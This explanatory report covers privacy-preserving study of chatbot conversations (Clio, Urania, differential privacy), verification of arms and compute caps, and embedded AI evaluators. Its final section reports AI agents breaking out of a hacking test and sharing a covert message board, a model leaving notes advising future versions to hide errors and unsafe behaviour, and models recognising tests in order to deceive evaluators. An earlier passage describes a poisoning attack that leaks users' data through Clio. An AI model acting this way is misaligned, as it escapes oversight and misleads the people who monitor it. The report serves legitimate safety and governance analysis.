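For example, a developer can publish a count after adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value *z* is proportional to *e*^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* is the scale. One person can change the count, and so shift the peak of the published value's distribution, by at most 1. This changes the density at any point by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*). Setting *b* to 1/ε makes that bound *e*^ε, which is the limit in the definition.

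If ε is 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8. When 1,000 users have asked for help with their tax returns, the published figure might be 1,003, an error too small to matter to an overseer. When three users have asked for help making a nerve agent, the same noise makes the figure unreliable. There is an 11% chance that the published figure will be zero or less. If nobody had asked, there would be an 11% chance of a figure of three or more.

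The privacy budgets of separate answers add up, a rule known as basic composition. Ten such counts have a total ε of 5, and *e*⁵ is about 148, so in the worst case an attacker could go from 50% to over 99% sure. For example, someone could ask the same question ten times and average the answers, which would cancel out much of the noise. The developer could keep the total at 0.5 by giving each answer a budget of 0.05, but the noise in each would then be ten times larger.

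| True count | Typical error with one question (ε = 0.5) | Typical error with ten questions sharing ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 | 6% | 57% |
| 3 | 94% | 943% |

### The 2020 US census

The largest test of differential privacy so far was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau has to publish detailed population figures, which states use to draw voting districts, but the law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. Its staff tried a reconstruction attack on the 2010 tables. They built a record of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity for every resident, and reported that 46% of these records matched the real ones exactly. By linking the records to commercial data that included names, they could correctly identify about 17% of the population. For 2020, the Bureau added differentially private noise to most figures below the state level.

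Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated random guessing and concluded that most of the matches would have happened by chance. The Bureau's defenders reply that looking at the average misses the people most at risk. If someone differs from all their neighbours, their record can be easy to reconstruct even though it is hard to guess correctly.

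Other critics accepted the danger but objected to errors in the new figures. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested trial versions and found that they tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas. The researchers also warned that states would struggle to draw districts with equal populations. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court refused to block it in 2021.

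The Bureau responded to complaints about accuracy by weakening the privacy protection. It raised the total ε for the redistricting figures from 12.2 in a trial version to 19.61 in the final one. Since *e*^19.61 is over 300 million, the guarantee provides very little protection in the worst case, although a real attacker would have to combine a great many tables to get near that limit. The Bureau still had to decide for itself how to weigh a wrong population figure against an exposed person, but using the formula meant it had to state its choice as a number that other people could criticise.

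### Clio

Conversations are harder to protect than census forms because they have no fixed set of boxes to count, and a single sentence can identify someone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to study what people do with Claude:

1. *Summarise.* A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
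2. *Group.* Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar texts close together. It then sorts nearby answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. *Describe.* A model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. *Audit.* A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
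5. *Arrange.* Clio organises the remaining clusters into broad categories and narrower ones, which analysts can explore on a map.

Analysts see a title such as "Optimize and model transportation systems and traffic flow" instead of anyone's words. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

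Anthropic then ran Clio on a million conversations. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of the total, and conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. Handa and others later used Clio on more than four million conversations to find out which tasks people do with Claude at work.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say differential privacy is difficult to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and measure how much private information gets through. Most of these layers depend on a model following its instructions. The audit of 5,000 conversations is good evidence that they work on ordinary conversations, but not that they would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

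### Studies by outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the studies on its own servers and gave the researchers only clusters and totals. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

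The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, although this finding depends on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated.

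Privacy here meant that nobody could read the conversations to check the results. Claude's answers depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, and Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. An overseer who trusted the resulting clusters would conclude that the model was far more harmful than it is.

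The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than typical Claude users, so some questions that worked on WildChat failed on real Claude conversations.

Anthropic limited its right of review to protecting users' privacy and its own confidential information, withholding details that could help people break its rules, and checking the research for accuracy. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. It shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld details of how users had got around its safeguards. These limits seem reasonable, but the researchers had to trust that Anthropic had run their questions on a fair sample of real conversations, because neither Clio nor differential privacy lets outsiders verify the output. Running the analysis in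 a secure enclave might allow them to.

### An attack on Clio

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. The researchers could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

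The Imperial team worked only from published material. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more powerful attacker, who plants conversations in the data to make the system reveal someone else's private information. They attacked their own copy of Clio, which they ran on 1,000 WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical conversations that served as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

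When the copy used Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 34% to 39% of targets, depending on the method. An educated guess without Clio's output was right for 22%. When the attacker answered only if the output clearly contained the target's disease, it answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, it answered for 65% and was nearly always right. Annamalai and colleagues tested the automated privacy audit separately and found that it missed major leaks.

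The attack becomes much less effective as the number of conversations grows. An attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently expose 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's outside studies each used about 250,000 conversations, so an ordinary user probably faces little danger. Annamalai and colleagues answer that a privacy system has to protect everyone in the data, including the 2% who could still be exposed.

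Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or which question Claude would be answering. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past a human review. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information in advance. Anthropic's list of threats includes both planted conversations and malicious researchers, but it treats them separately, while the objection is about the two combined. The objection becomes stronger as Anthropic admits more researchers.

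### Urania

A formal guarantee would make this argument unnecessary. Differential privacy, by definition, covers every pair of data sets that differ by one record, including data sets full of planted conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that offers such a guarantee. Peter Kairouz, who helped design that system, also co-wrote *CLIOPATRA*, the best-known attack on its rival, Clio.

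Urania starts like Clio, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. The remaining steps are different:

1. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster that then falls below a threshold.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation in a sample from the cluster, using a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones.
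4. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

Urania's last step protects privacy even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. The model that writes the description has no access to the conversations, so it cannot reveal anything private beyond the noisy keywords. Differential privacy also holds under post-processing, meaning that nothing done to a protected result afterwards can weaken the guarantee.

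The total privacy budget, ε, is the sum of the budgets for choosing cluster centres, measuring cluster sizes and counting keywords. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the budget does not grow with the number of clusters. Choosing the keyword list can also use some of the budget.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million conversations, treating the topics found by a simplified, unprotected version of Clio as correct. The table shows how many of those topics Urania recovered. Each total ε is the sum of the separate budgets, including 1 for the keyword list.

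| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell, from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering algorithm, which finds fewer useful centres as its budget shrinks, and they suspect that it systematically leaves out certain types of conversation. An overseer would need to know which types, since they could be the ones that matter for oversight.

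Even the "high privacy" setting is not very private by the formula. Its total of 5 is the same as for the ten counts in the worked example, which could in theory make an attacker over 99% sure. So in this test Urania lost nine-tenths of the topics and still had only a weak privacy guarantee. When a language model compared descriptions from the two systems, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But both systems did poorly when a model marked their descriptions separately, each averaging less than 1.4 out of 5.

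*SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that can provide strict differential privacy. It leaves out most other systems because they cannot protect the data throughout the process.

### Urania on real conversations

Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit pictures. They reported a total ε of at most 0.04 across all their published results. At that level, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular record is in the data can become at most 51% sure.

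This is far better than the figures in the 2025 test, and random sampling probably explains much of the improvement. If each conversation has only a small chance of being in a study, an attacker cannot be sure that a given conversation was included. For example, if the chance is 1%, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 on the sample has an ε of only about 0.04 for the whole population. A company with a huge number of conversations can leave most of them out and still have enough to study, but a small developer cannot.

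The study sorted conversations into about 800 clusters, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". Nearly 80% of the conversations in clusters about social media trends involved pictures of people. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also compared countries, which Clio does not allow. They could not look at any of the prompts, so they tried publicly posted ones to see what the pictures might look like.

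They gave up some detail in return, but the losses are small for a study of broad habits. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution, and the noise made it impossible to compare precisely how many words, nouns and adjectives people used for different purposes.

The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it weakens for people who have many. Someone with 20 conversations has a combined ε of up to 0.8, which could raise an attacker's confidence about that person from 50% to 69%. That is still reasonable protection, but with the privacy budgets in the 2025 test, the combined guarantee would be almost meaningless. Liu and colleagues describe a guarantee for whole users as an open problem.

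### Rare and serious misuse

An overseer can use studies like these to learn whether many people rely on a chatbot for legal advice, or whether a type of misuse is becoming common, but not to learn whether one person is planning an attack. Differential privacy rules out the latter by definition, because no single record may noticeably change the result. Clio discards small clusters for the same reason, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

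Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour, but this describes Clio's use for studying general patterns. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and it can link the results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this and describe the safeguards used instead. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read its conversations in a secure environment, and Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

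This approach has caught people whom a check of single conversations would have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed that someone was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. That abuse was visible as a pattern across many conversations, but to find a lone attacker, a developer has to examine every conversation separately, usually with an automated classifier.

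Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers and found that they had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had also flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

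False alarms matter more when the target is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10 million conversations are about planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would have to read over 1,000 innocent conversations for each dangerous one they found. The same arithmetic applies to scanning private messages.

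A newer proposal searches conversations where the customer stores them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all conversations with its most powerful models for 30 days to look for cyberattacks, and business customers objected. In November it offered them an alternative, described in Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers can store the conversations on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both parties and gives the customer details of the conversations, but Anthropic cannot see the data.

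This should work well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief using a stolen account, since the customer then has a strong reason to investigate. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert would warn them that something had been detected and leave them to decide what to do about it. Anthropic could presumably suspend a customer after repeated alerts, but without knowing what the customer had done. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing a system that would go further and hide conversations from the company even while its models are processing them. Any search for misuse would then have to run inside that system, and nobody at OpenAI could read a flagged conversation to check whether the alarm was false.

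## Could rival states check limits on AI without exposing their secrets?

Rival states have more to fear from each other's inspectors than a developer has from an evaluator. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power (compute) either could use to train an AI model. Each would want to check the other's data centres, which may also hold military projects and the weights of the country's best models. No court could punish either side for misusing what its inspectors saw. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and physicists have compared two objects in experiments without learning what was inside them. The methods proposed for AI are less mature, and those that monitor known computers will miss any that a state keeps secret.

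### Why states refuse inspections

Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Rivals could save much of this money by agreeing to limits, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

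In their model, state B can secretly build a new weapon, and state A can respond with war or an arms race. The two states can instead agree that B will not arm and A will give B better terms in their disputes. Such a deal has to meet two requirements.

The *transparency requirement* is that A must be likely enough to catch B cheating. B will keep to the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

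The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, giving B a position worth *W*, compared with *V* if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the new weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which has probability τ. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both states value the future a little less than the present.

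For example, suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Without a deal the states will fight, which leaves A with 6 and B with 3 and destroys the other 1. The new weapon would raise B's share to 9. If *k* is 0.06, λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.48, and A needs at least a 48% chance of detecting each attempt.

The *security requirement* is that inspections must not make A want to attack. In the example, B could get about 3.2 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so a deal has to offer B at least that much. If the inspectors learned enough to raise the share A expects to get from a war from 6 to more than about 6.5, the deal could no longer satisfy both states. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, because any level that gives A a good enough chance of catching B also reveals too much to A.

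In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The inspections could even be imperfect. A method that gives evidence of compliance without revealing military secrets could therefore lead states to accept agreements they would otherwise reject.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it protected most fiercely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of an agency that concealed weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took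 the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so rivals could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so checking limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become.

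In the third case, from the Cold War, the United States proposed in the early 1980s that inspectors looking for intermediate-range nuclear missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American military technology. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. The United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

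Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This total includes money the states would have spent for other reasons, so it does not show how much the fear of inspectors cost. The cases do show that governments took the problem seriously and that changing the method of inspection could sometimes solve it.

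A large AI data centre is difficult to hide from satellites, but its appearance does not show whether it is training a banned model or running a permitted one. A state could therefore count many of its rival's data centres without permission, but would need the rival's cooperation to find out what they were being used for.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers. To verify that a state is dismantling the warheads themselves, an inspector has to know that they are real, but measuring them directly would reveal their design. Engineers have tried to solve this with an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The machine still records secret measurements, so the warhead's owner, known as the host, must be sure that the inspector cannot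 extract them, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the light.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret. It uses a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, and compares other warheads with it. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, explain how an inspection could work:

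1. *Agree on a blank result.* The detectors are devices in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The two sides choose a neutron dose that would leave, say, 1,200 bubbles in each detector if nothing stood in the way.
2. *Prepare the negative.* In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through each part of a warhead. If a detector behind a thick part would gain 300 bubbles, the host gives it 900 in advance. A detector that would gain 800 gets 400.
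3. *Shuffle the detectors.* The host brings one preloaded set for the reference warhead and one for the warhead under inspection. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which.
4. *Expose both warheads.* Each warhead adds its own pattern of bubbles to the preloaded ones. If the warheads match and the host has been honest, every detector ends up with about 1,200.
5. *Count and repeat.* The inspector counts the bubbles, and can repeat the test from other angles or with neutrons of different energies.

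A match therefore looks as if the beam had passed through empty air. The counts still vary randomly, with a standard deviation of √1,200, or about 35, but this variation contains no information about the warhead. The inspector could have generated similar numbers without measuring the warhead, so the test satisfies the formal definition of zero knowledge.

If the warhead under inspection is a fake and lets 500 neutrons leave bubbles where a real one would let 300, the detector ends up with 1,400 bubbles instead of 1,200. The host could try to hide the difference by preparing a special negative for the fake. But the inspector has a 50% chance of putting the detectors with that negative behind the reference warhead, and then neither result will be blank. Over five rounds, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing right every time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% by then.

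The method guarantees secrecy only to an honest host. If the negative does not match the warhead, the result is not blank and may reveal part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

The method developed from one that Glaser, Barak and Goldston presented in 2012 in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They explained it with two bags of marbles. To prove that the bags hold the same number, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

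### Experiments on cubes and cylinders

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on a hidden arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes. When the second arrangement was identical to the first, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the blank value. The test clearly detected three fakes, in which the researchers had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. An identical arrangement would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test.

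The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and Philippe and colleagues say the method still needs tests with nuclear materials. Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes (versions of an element with different masses) in similar ways, so a host might substitute reactor-grade plutonium for weapons-grade without the test detecting the swap.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) addressed this weakness with slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host hides each object's composition by adding a filter whose contents the inspector does not know. The same filter stays in place for both objects, so any difference between the readings must come from the objects.

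The researchers used molybdenum and tungsten to represent two isotopes of plutonium. The test rejected objects with the wrong proportions of the metals after measurements of about five minutes each. A fake with the right proportions but the wrong shape passed from the front but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. Earlier simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* had put the measurement time at under a second with established neutron sources. However, explosives block most of the slow neutrons used in the test, so the host would first have to take the warhead apart and remove its plutonium core.

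A larger problem is that both methods show only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Engel and Danagoulian would have inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a deployed weapon at random as the reference. This is a sensible precaution, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. But inspectors would be inferring that the weapon is real from where they found it, not from measuring it, and both sides would then have to guard it closely to prevent a switch. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reported that researchers had still not fully formulated an optimal procedure after decades of work.

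### Checking a cap on training compute

To check a cap on training compute, an inspector only has to compare the total used with the limit in the treaty, so no reference object is needed. The difficulty is knowing that the total is complete. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposes a way to check this using three measures: chips that occasionally record the weights they are working on, training records that let a developer explain those weights, and monitoring of the chip supply.

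Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. An inspection based on Shavit's proposal could go as follows:

1. Each state declares its AI chips, and inspectors compare the list with the records of chip makers.
2. During training, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
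3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which training run each one came from.
4. A computer that both states trust repeats randomly chosen parts of the run. It starts from one saved version of the model and checks whether the declared data and settings lead to the next.
5. The computer adds up the calculations in the whole run and reports whether the total is under the cap.

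Random sampling makes verification manageable. If a state has a million declared chips and uses 1% of them for a banned run, inspecting 300 chips at random has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. Repeating 1% of a training run to check it would add about 1% to the computation. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would take far more computation and is unrealistic for now.

Repeating parts of a training run does not show where its starting weights came from. A developer could train a model in secret, then declare its weights to be the random starting point of a much smaller run. To prevent this, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes that the developer commit in advance to the random number that determines the starting weights, so that it cannot pass off trained weights as random ones.

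Choi and colleagues also found a way to check the data without repeating the training. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a saved version should do unusually well on the data the developer says came immediately before it. In their experiments, the checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proving how a developer trained a model. But whoever runs the checks needs the weights and the data, so between rival states they too would have to run on the trusted computer.

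| Stage | What the inspecting state learns | What stays hidden | How the other state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | How many chips there are and where | What the chips are calculating | Leave some off the list |
| Reading fingerprints | That a chip held a particular set of weights | The weights | Tamper with the chip so that it records something else |
| Repeating parts of the run | Whether the records are consistent | The weights, data and methods, if the trusted computer is secure | Hide earlier training in the starting weights |
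| Adding up the total | Whether the run was under the cap | The exact amount of compute | Present one run as several unrelated ones |

The inspector learns least at the last stage and perhaps most at the first, which reveals where the data centres are. An adversary could use that list to target them with bombs or cyberattacks, and cryptography cannot hide a building from the people inspecting it. A state might therefore want to exempt its military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors could have gathered targeting information. They think such a deal can still be worthwhile. Under an AI treaty, though, an exempt base with enough chips could carry out the whole banned run.

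The two states would also have to agree on who builds the trusted computer. China might suspect that an American chip had a hidden way to leak its data, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese one would approve false records. This is the same dispute as the one over the information barrier's light, but the stakes are higher because a leak could expose the weights.

### Computers that nobody declared

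Inspecting the chips on the list cannot reveal a banned run on unlisted chips, however many are inspected. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a secret site with 10,000 chips would pass the cap of 10²⁶ calculations in about 290 days, and one with 100,000 would pass it in about 29. A state could also rent computers in a country outside the treaty.

The slower run gives the other state more time to notice. If satellites, spies and informants together had a 10% chance of finding the site each month, they would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten months. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that risk might be enough to deter a state that had a lot to lose if the treaty collapsed. But a finished model is easier to hide than a battleship, because the state could copy its weights and move them elsewhere. Finding the site after training had ended might therefore be too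 late.

Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, before anyone can hide them. This works best when a few companies make all the advanced chips and cooperate with inspectors, but present policy is moving away from those conditions. In November 2026, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors will learn less from American sales records about how many it has, and will need access to Chinese factories as well.

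Two long studies from 2025 look for ways to combine imperfect checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods that rely on people matter most for secret sites, because an engineer who works at one can report it even if none of its chips are on the list. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these methods, but they say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

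*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although verifying some would require substantial investment in equipment. The two studies are compatible, since engineers may know how to build a device long before a government trusts it to withstand a determined rival. FlashProve and the other fast proof systems of 2026 could help enforce a rule about which models a state may use, but they could not reveal a training run that the state never declared.

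### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not announced a cap on training or any inspections. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses AI.

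In November, Bessent said the United States also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Comparing methods is much easier than checking results, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing what its own models can do.

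Even the incident channel will require some disclosure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September summit's modest results.

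Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement would also be much harder to verify than a cap on compute. To find out whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation, an inspector would need to see inside a rival's military command, where almost everything else is secret too.

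## What happens when evaluators cannot say in advance what they need to see?

Proofs, enclaves and noisy counts can protect a developer's secrets because someone has decided beforehand what to ask, which investigators often cannot do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate. METR's report in August concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to know how the test's scoring worked. An investigator who made the obvious guess, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, could have had a program search their messages for stolen answers and return only "yes" or "no", but neither result would have revealed their interest in the scoring. An outsider also could not have asked about the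 unauthorised message board that the report described without already knowing it existed. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal systems or staff. They can follow a clue from a transcript to the code that produced it, and then to the engineer who wrote the code, but they will also see secrets unrelated to the question. Developers therefore rely on contracts that limit what an evaluator may look at and publish. OpenAI agreed to several sets of terms with evaluators in 2026, which differ widely in how much the public can learn.

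### Searching for something nobody has described

Suppose a model has tried to disable its developer's monitoring in 1 out of every 100,000 transcripts (records of what it wrote and did). An evaluator who reads a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of missing every case. The evaluator would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

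Software could instead search every transcript inside an enclave, so that no person reads them, but someone has to tell it what to look for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a finding published by OpenAI that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Few outsiders would have thought to search for that. A language model could search more broadly for anything suspicious, but someone would still have to read what it flagged to check whether it was right.

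After seeing one odd transcript, the evaluator may also want to know whether a monitor flagged it, who saw the alert, and what that person did next. The answers are in different systems, and some may exist only in people's memories. An enclave would need a newly approved program for each question, and the evaluator would still have to interview engineers about anything that was not recorded.

### The case for access beyond queries

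The argument for deeper access predates the 2026 incidents. Stephen Casper and colleagues made it in a 2024 paper, with contributions from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises the reasoning. Evaluations at the time were often "black-box", meaning that they studied only a model's inputs and outputs. Rigorous evaluations should also use "white-box" methods, which look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does. Knowing why gives an evaluator more confidence that the model is safe.

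By September 2026, Apollo Research wanted access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release, often all that outsiders could do, comes too late. A model may do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The Hugging Face attack also arose well before outsiders usually test.

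Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the developer's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

Apollo's other concern is that models may recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can also deceive people could appear harmless during the test and behave differently afterwards (Apollo Research, May 2026).

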